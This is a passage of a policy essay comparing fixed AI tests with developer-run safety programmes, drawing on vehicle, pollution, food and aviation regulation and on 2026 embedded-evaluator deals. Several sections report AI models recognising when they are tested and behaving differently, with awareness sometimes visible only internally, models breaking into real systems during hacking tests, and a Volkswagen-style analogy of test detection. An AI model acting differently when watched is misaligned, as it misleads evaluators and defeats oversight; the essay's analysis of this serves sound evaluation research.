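An experiment by Anthropic is more informative because the researchers directly changed the model's awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* explains that they suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious situations. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

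Transcripts don't reliably show when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic compared what Claude Mythos Preview wrote with signals inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, reports clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in one set of behavioural tests. In 6.5% of all turns the signs were only internal, so anyone reading the transcripts would have missed about six in seven of the turns that showed awareness. The problem doesn't seem to be fading. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

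Developer-run tests have this weakness too, but a developer can do more about it. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes test scenarios that Anthropic based on transcripts of real work inside the company. A government has no such transcripts unless the law lets it ask for them, and a published test that never changes is the easiest kind to learn to recognise. Li and colleagues want it to become standard practice to measure how recognisable tests are and report this with the results. A rule could still require developers to do so, and it would probably stay useful for longer than any particular test.

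### When a legal measure loses its purpose

Lawmakers often can't measure what worries them, so they regulate something related that they can measure. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock study how this goes wrong in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. For example, in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never legally "in orbit". It could still attack from space and avoid American early-warning radar. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

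Laws on frontier AI use training compute in a similar way. California's legislature is concerned about models that could help kill people, and it set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a developer can count operations before anyone tests the model. The threshold works as long as dangerous models need a lot of training compute and few harmless ones do.

Engineers keep changing that relationship, as OpenAI did with o1, and they also keep making training more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth as many after about 3.3 years, and California's law would no longer cover it. A threshold can also cover models it doesn't need to, such as a weather model that took 10²⁶ operations to train but would be useless to a terrorist.

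Winter and Bullock accept that an imperfect measure can be worth having if, like a speed limit, it is easy to follow and enforce. They suggest using fewer such measures, reviewing them often and stating the rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and regulators can see when a measure no longer serves that purpose.

A pass mark, like a compute threshold, is a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, but mistakes in the pass mark are usually more serious. A badly placed threshold makes some companies run unnecessary tests and lets others avoid tests they should run, whereas a badly chosen pass mark gives a dangerous model an official pass. That may be worse than having no result if customers and officials then stop checking for danger.

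### How long the writing takes

The EU has had trouble writing detailed standards even for uses of AI that people understand fairly well. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. They missed the deadline of the end of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency procedures to publish the main documents by late 2026.

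The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had to follow them without the standards meant to explain how. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and most of the rules will now start sixteen months late.

Much of this drafting concerned how companies should manage risk rather than what score they should reach, so fixed tests don't explain the whole delay. Detailed text takes a long time to write when dozens of countries and companies have to agree on it. The EU's Code for general-purpose models, which leaves tests and risk tiers to developers, took about ten months.

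A fixed test is worth writing only if it stays useful for much longer than it takes to write, and frontier AI tests have recently done badly by that standard. New York City took 17 months to go from a vote on its hiring law to a final formula. At that pace, a regulator who started writing SWE-bench Verified into a rule on the day it came out would have finished about a month before OpenAI abandoned the test.

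### Tests for cars that drive themselves

Vehicle regulators have tried both approaches. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. Within those limits it is very exact. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than:

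**closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds**

For a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, that is just over one second. An inspector can check it on a test track. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

A driverless taxi in a city encounters far more situations than a car on a motorway, and nobody could list them all. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles therefore combines test scenarios with an audit of the maker's safety management system, and requires makers to report how their vehicles perform in service. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a similar draft global regulation on automated driving. Its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, was due to vote on the draft that June.

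Regulation No. 157 already required an audit of the maker's safety processes, and the newer rules keep physical tests, so regulators did not simply swap tests for audits. They changed how much of the safety case could rest on a list of manoeuvres. That depended on how narrow the task was, so the comparison favours fixed tests for narrow AI products and programmes for general-purpose models. Car regulators also had decades of crash testing to build on, while AI regulators have no such history.

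### Choosing how specific to be

Schuett and colleagues ask two sets of questions about each requirement. The first is about the most detail the requirement should contain, and the second is about whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply that detail.

| How specific, at most? | Who should write the detail? |
|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risk? | Who has the expertise and information? |
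| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it? | How often will the text need updating, and how hard is that? |
| How much does legal certainty matter? | Whose incentives fit the aim of the rule? |
| Do companies' incentives fit the aim of the rule? | Can the body that delegates oversee the one that drafts? |

They applied these questions to nine safety practices on a British government list. Reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because officials know what information they want and companies have reasons to withhold it. They concluded that requirements for model evaluations should be abstract at every level, even in voluntary standards. The science was too young for specific requirements, and the best way to elicit a model's abilities can differ from one model to the next, so a model's developers are usually best at testing it.

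The framework doesn't specify how much weight to give each of its eight questions. For model evaluations, poor understanding of the risk is a reason to use a general principle, while companies' commercial interests could be a reason to use a fixed rule. Two people could give the same eight answers and reach opposite conclusions because one worries more about those interests. Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool".

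Their advice to begin with principles and add detail later depends on regulators and outside parties closely watching how developers apply the principles, and on governments urgently hiring experts. UN car rules moved in the other direction, from exact manoeuvres to broader duties, but regulators there began with an easy case, while frontier AI regulators have to begin with a hard one.

### The assumptions, two years on

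The advice rests on seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues set out in 2024. Evidence from 2026 supports some of them much better than others.

| Assumption | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand frontier AI risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Supported |
| Many safety practices are new | Supported |
| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Mostly supported |
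| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Plausible, but it supports both sides |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Weaker than in 2024 |
| Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Supported for large companies |

The two assumptions about immature science have held up best. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low". After its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, it raised that rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty. A fixed limit based on the earlier rating would have been out of date within months.

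Developers still have advantages that outsiders can't easily match. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on internal methods, large computing budgets or model settings that the public cannot use. But useful ideas no longer come only from companies. For example, two of the people who worked on *EvalDetectBench* are at the UK's AI Security Institute. The EU's AI Office now has powers to investigate, so the information gap depends partly on whether officials use them.

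The conflict of interest doesn't clearly favour either exact rules or general principles. Schuett and colleagues admit that it could justify exact rules, because companies may bend a vague principle, but that it could also justify general principles, because companies may game an exact rule. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published findings that cast doubt on their own safety tests, which is encouraging, but outsiders can't know what they chose not to publish.

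Legal uncertainty is a minor issue for the large developers, though a small laboratory at the frontier might struggle with it.

The case for starting with principles depends on officials being able to judge a programme well even if they couldn't have written the test, and the little evidence available is not reassuring. New York City's enforcement agency missed most of the possible breaches that state auditors found in published hiring audits, even though those audits followed a fixed formula. A frontier developer's programme is much harder to judge. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's November 2026 biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the company's next danger threshold but complained that nobody could tell what score would have reached it. An official would have the same difficulty, though one with legal powers could insist on an answer.

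### What would settle it

Governments could test the claim about officials' judgement fairly cheaply by giving several teams of examiners the same developers' programmes, with faults planted in some of them. The faults might include a threshold set too high or a week of elicitation where a month was needed. If most teams found most of the faults and agreed about which programmes were sound, that would strongly support starting with principles. If they missed the faults or contradicted one another, a crude fixed test might be the safer choice, even though it would become outdated.

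A government could find out whether fixed tests work by writing a private test, giving it to every frontier model before release and checking whether it predicted later trouble better than the developers' own tests did. Disasters are too rare to provide enough data, so the trial would have to count lesser events, such as confirmed cases of misuse or safeguards that outsiders defeated. With a few dozen models a year, a clear answer could take several years. It would take less time to learn how long the test stays useful. If it still separated stronger models from weaker ones after three years, with only its questions refreshed, the objection that fixed tests go stale would be much weaker.

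## What happened in other industries

Governments have used fixed rules and required programmes for decades in factories, food plants, aircraft and cars. Coglianese and Crum cite two studies, one of toxic chemicals and one of fruit juice, and both found benefits, though they accept that good results are "never guaranteed". Each approach has also had a notorious failure, one involving Boeing's 737 MAX and the other Volkswagen's diesel cars.

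### Factories that had to write a plan

During the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how to prevent toxic pollution. Each plant had to review its processes and draw up its own rules and projects for polluting less, but the laws set no limits on emissions.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treated these laws as a natural experiment. The study followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those covered by planning laws with those that were not. It measured the pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, whether the plant took steps to prevent pollution at source, and how many chemicals it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind the study, say that plants under planning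 laws cut their releases more and were more likely to take preventive steps. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants.

The benefit may not last. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the National Academies report that classified rules by means and ends, cites Bennear's study and others as evidence that the effect is hard to sustain. Managers fix the easy problems first, and at some firms the yearly plan then becomes a formality.

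The states chose to pass these laws, and one that did might also have started inspecting plants more often, which could have affected the result. Following the same plants over time removes the effect of lasting differences between states, but not of a change that happened at the same time as the law. The study also measured total pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of something far more poisonous.

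The plants also reported their own figures, and only for chemicals they used in amounts above a threshold. If the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds a year, a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 sees its reported releases drop to zero, although it pollutes almost as much as before. A companion study of Massachusetts, which Stavins and Miller summarise, found that up to 40% of the state's apparent decline could come from plants slipping below the threshold. Plants in other states could also slip below it, so this would distort Bennear's comparison only if planning laws made it more common.

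Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, examined plants owned by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2001 and found that those in states with compulsory planning and reporting adopted more pollution prevention. But *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, found that voluntary programmes reduced releases by 11–15%. Some of the benefit of compulsory programmes may therefore come from the attention and advice they bring rather than from the legal duty.

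Coglianese and Nash also looked at programmes run by agencies and by private customers, and found results ranging from "clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". In one voluntary federal scheme, some 300 metal-finishing firms showed large improvements, but many of the improvements came before the scheme began. They concluded that such methods were too unreliable to be the main method of environmental protection. Coglianese now recommends them as the main approach to AI. The two positions are compatible if fixed rules would do even worse for AI, but the factory data can't show whether they would.

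### Juice, plans and pasteurisation

In October 1996, apple juice caused a large outbreak of food poisoning in the United States. The FDA responded with a rule, completed in January 2001, that required juice producers to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). Under HACCP, a producer lists the ways its juice could become contaminated, picks the points in production where it can prevent contamination, sets limits at those points, monitors them and keeps records.

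*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. It uses federal data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group covered by a rule and subtracts the change in a group outside it.

That result is real and matters to people, but it is hard to credit to the planning. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* explains that the FDA's scientific advisers had recommended HACCP together with a "5-log" performance standard, which requires killing 99.999% of the target germs. Most producers can meet such a standard by pasteurising. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research centre, concludes that "the solution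 was not HACCP, it was pasteurization". If so, the study is better evidence for a fixed standard than for a plan.

The timing causes fewer problems. Large producers had to comply by January 2002, small ones by January 2003 and very small ones by January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. In July 1998, in time for that autumn's cider, the FDA issued a separate rule requiring warning labels on untreated juice, according to FoodReview. The labels were in place for most of the period before HACCP, so they could explain the later fall only if shoppers took years to react. Outbreaks are a bigger problem, because one contaminated batch can sicken hundreds of people and shift the average for several years.

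The FDA expected the juice rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center. That works out to between $45,000 and $50,000 for each illness avoided. For juice, a regulator could at least do this calculation and argue about whether the cost was justified.

### What fixed limits achieved

Fixed rules have a mixed record too. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its "Cluster Rule", which combined limits on air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills. Gray and Shadbegian compared the EPA's forecasts with what happened at about 150 mills between 1991 and 2009. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the predicted 99%. Toxic air pollution fell by less than predicted, and in some estimates they could not distinguish the fall from chance.

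Chloroform was easy to regulate because it came mainly from bleaching pulp with chlorine, and mills could switch to another bleach. The regulator knew the cause and the fix, and both were much the same at every mill.

*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* looked at the EPA's technology-based standards for toxic air pollution in several industries. It estimated that oil refineries, drug makers and wood-furniture makers achieved little or no extra reduction while they were coming into compliance. These figures can't be fairly compared with Bennear's, since the rules covered different plants and chemicals, but they weaken the assumption that a rule with exact requirements will produce a dependable result.

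### Judging rules by disasters that don't happen

Toxic releases and food poisoning happen often enough for regulators to count cases, but the main fear in other industries is a rare catastrophe, such as a pipeline explosion or an offshore blowout. The Transportation Research Board's committee studied these industries and found that regulators could seldom tell from accident data whether their rules worked.

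Before April 2010, US offshore drilling had highly specific rules and few major accidents, and many observers thought the rules worked well. Then the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Investigators criticised the regime for addressing individual risks but neglecting how machinery and people interact. The government then also required companies to run safety management systems. The committee could not say whether this had reduced the risk, since a decade without a major accident may be luck, and one disaster can make a sound regime look ineffective.

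Required programmes are also harder to evaluate than other rules because most large firms already have some kind of safety system, and the effect of a new law is only what it adds. Many offshore drilling contractors work in several countries, and a company that had written safety plans for the British regulator for years might change very little when the United States began requiring one. Costs are hard to estimate too, because each firm responds differently.

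The committee found signs of evasion under both approaches. Offshore workers use "pencil-whipping" to mean filling in extensive safety paperwork that has little to do with the work. Some small chemical firms avoided a planning rule by moving chemicals off-site to get below its threshold, and stored some of them unsafely. Under performance tests, firms may "teach to the test" or make up the data. A test can also measure the wrong thing, as with medicine packaging that children can't open but many adults can't open either.

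Before starting work, offshore operators in Britain and Norway must satisfy the regulator that their safety plans rest on rigorous analysis, and both regulators employ large technical staffs to check. The US pipeline regulator inspects plans after they are in use, which takes fewer experts. It has been adding detail to its requirements because some operators performed poorly, whereas British and Norwegian officials have deliberately limited the detail in theirs, fearing that firms would stop thinking for themselves. The US offshore regulator, which finds it hard to hire specialists, requires outside audits every three years.

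The committee concluded that claims for either approach are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. Coglianese, one of its 14 members, also helped develop the best-known theory of required programmes and the case for applying them to AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, since they know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few engineers. From 2009, Boeing itself selected and managed the employees who did this work at the company. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

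The certification plans for the 737 MAX set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the FAA's rules. Early in the project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Early versions could move that part by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees per activation and allowed the software to activate at low speeds. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was faulty.

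Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not understand how powerful it had become. Boeing asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing had a strong motive to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time.

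The FAA also missed a worrying test result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, a figure from FAA guidance. Congressional investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure.

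Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a fix, so missing information doesn't fully explain the crashes.

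In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a large-aircraft manufacturer picks to act for it, and must assign advisers to whom those employees can speak directly.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew.
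- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers face penalties for putting pressure on the employees who act for the FAA.

Congress also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are themselves a form of management-based regulation. It evidently thought that the FAA had overseen delegation badly but could not realistically take back all the work.

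### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits the nitrogen oxides a car may emit, and in the 2000s and early 2010s regulators checked compliance mainly with a laboratory test. A driver put the car on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds while instruments sampled the exhaust. Carmakers ran most of these tests themselves and reported the results, and the EPA repeated some of the tests.

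The emissions test procedure was public, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software to detect it. According to the EPA, the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including roughly half a million in the United States. A back-check, in which the EPA repeated the company's test, would have produced the same clean result, because the software would have detected that test too.

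Researchers outside government discovered the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted evidence to show European regulators. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens: a Jetta that emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat that emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagen results.

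Volkswagen offered technical explanations and in December 2014 began a recall to update the software. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. California and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after this refusal, in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests had raised the suspicion.

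Regulators kept numerical limits but made the tests less predictable. Within days of announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. The EU had begun work on road tests with portable instruments before the scandal, and introduced them for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Because road results vary with traffic, hills and weather, the EU at first let diesel cars emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre in these tests, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. It later tightened this allowance. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to check cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

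Road tests are harder to cheat than laboratory tests, but they needed a looser limit because chance affects their results more. A laboratory can run the same test twice and get nearly the same answer, so its limit can be tight.

### Certifying the company instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began piloting something close to a developer-run programme for medical software. The agency's system of reviewing each device suited slow-changing hardware better than software, which companies update often. Under the proposed "Pre-Cert" scheme, the FDA would examine a company's record and practices in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could release its lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and the FDA would monitor how the products performed in use.

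The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Samsung, to try out company appraisals and a streamlined review. It couldn't waive the law for them, so any real product still had to go through an existing legal route to market. The companies put forward few suitable products, and several senators questioned whether the agency had the authority to run such a scheme.

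The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to put the idea into practice. During the pilot, it could not certify a group of companies, let them release products on that basis and compare the results with ordinary review. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a good company reliably makes safe software, but it does show that a legislature has to change the law before a regulator can learn much from such a trial.

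### Applying the record to AI

Researchers could study pollution planning because they had thousands of plants, yearly figures for each and states without such laws to compare them with. Researchers studying frontier AI have none of these. The few frontier developers mostly sell the same models everywhere, so one that changes its testing to comply with California's law changes it for customers in Texas as well. Even if harm fell after 2026, researchers would have no comparable group of developers outside the law. The offshore drilling contractors that worked in several countries posed the same problem.

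AI regulators could count less serious events, as aviation and offshore regulators do with near misses. The Transportation Research Board recommends tracking these precursors but warns that they may not correlate closely enough with the risk of disaster to serve as legal limits. For AI, the precursors might include a model escaping its test environment or outsiders defeating a safeguard. But California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many of these.

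The benefits of planning may also transfer poorly to AI because models change so quickly. A juice producer's pasteuriser will work as well on next year's juice as on this year's. Nuclear plants, which can change how often they test equipment using a method their regulator has approved, also have pumps and valves that stay much the same for decades. An AI developer's safeguards may not work on its next model, so it has to repeat much of the analysis several times a year. This repetition could keep the planning up to date, or it could turn the planning into routine paperwork sooner.

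The Boeing case applies to AI much more directly. Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator does, they are under pressure to release them, and they can change a system after officials have formed a view of it. A late revision that key reviewers did not know about made MCAS more dangerous. A developer could do something similar by giving a model new tools or more reasoning time after the main safety tests. Congress's remedies would be fairly easy to copy, particularly the duty to disclose systems that act without a human command and the direct communication between company testers and the regulator. Another option is to change who pays the testers, as researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

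Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but research on evaluation awareness suggests that an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, so even its developer may be misled. Less predictable tests modelled on ordinary use should help with AI, as they did with cars, but measurement will be harder. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so a portable instrument can measure them on a single drive. An AI model might behave well through a million ordinary conversations and give dangerous help in the next, and no instrument can detect that as reliably as an exhaust sensor detects nitrogen oxides.

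## Can a developer's testing be checked?

The researchers who caught Volkswagen did not work for the company. Most auditors are in a weaker position, because the firm they check also chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how this affects their work comes from pollution audits in Gujarat.

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues,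 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new scheme ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
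2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

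Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on particles from boiler chimneys, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, and the new scheme cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly at those in the new scheme, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

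About six months after the last audits, plants in the scheme also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11, though they give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

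Honest reports probably mattered because the regulator was willing to act. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants. An honest report on an AI model might achieve much less if the officials who receive it can't act on it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the scheme got them at the same time. Each year, about 30% of the plants in the scheme filed no audit, and the scheme did nothing about them.

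### How many results to repeat

A back-check can work with surprisingly few repeats. Suppose 10% of a developer's reported test results are false, and an inspector repeats 20 results chosen at random. Each repeat has a 90% chance of landing on a true result, so:

**chance of finding at least one false result = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%**

An inspector's chance of catching false results by repeating tests at random depends mainly on how common those results are, and hardly at all on the size of the file. Twenty repeats work about as well on 2,000 results as on 400. If only 1% are false, 20 repeats have an 18% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 300 to reach 95%. A developer that falsified only the result that would have blocked a release would probably escape a random check. An inspector should therefore always repeat the results that decided the release, and pick at random from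 the rest.

AI models are easier to recheck than factories in one way. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep the exact version of the model it tested, so an inspector can ask that version the same questions a year later.

Luck still affects the score. If a model breaks into a practice server in 10 of the developer's 50 attempts and 14 of the inspector's 50, the difference doesn't justify accusing the developer of lying, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. If the success rates were the same but each side made 1,000 attempts, with 200 successes for the developer and 280 for the inspector, chance would be a very poor explanation.

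An inspector can catch a false result by repeating the developer's test, but this won't show whether the test was too weak. If the developer put too little effort into elicitation, an inspector who follows the same procedure will get the same low score. To find out whether the model can score higher, the inspector has to try harder than the developer did, which takes much more access than rerunning a list of questions.

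### What evaluators may see and publish

Developers began to offer more of that access in 2026. In February and March, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using the companies' most capable internal models and reading the models' raw reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

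In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

So far only METR has those terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reasons to check a text about weapons before publication, but a right to redact dangerous details seems enough.

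Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. The table compares three of the arrangements.

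| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| **What they can examine** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| **What they can't see** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share |
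| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Limits on publication** | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-level". Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish those results. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about unreleased models, which may be the most capable. Transluce will still publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

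Apollo can't publish what an engineer tells it in an interview, such as that a test ended a week early, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

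Staff may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The three dispute that account, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz notes that all three had been closely involved in an outside inquiry into the company, and he expects their dismissal to make colleagues more cautious.

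OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let the company ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers have not yet fixed. But developers replace models so often that a report delayed by a few months could cover a model customers no longer use.

The narrow scope of the assessments may matter more than redaction or delay. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader assessment. The four organisations will carry out technical studies for OpenAI, but Mowshowitz observes that none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. At Anthropic, METR may publish assessments of the company's practices as well as its models.

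NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company has already opened more of its work than any American law requires. But researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo reports that it found no sign of models working against OpenAI, readers will need to know how much it could search.

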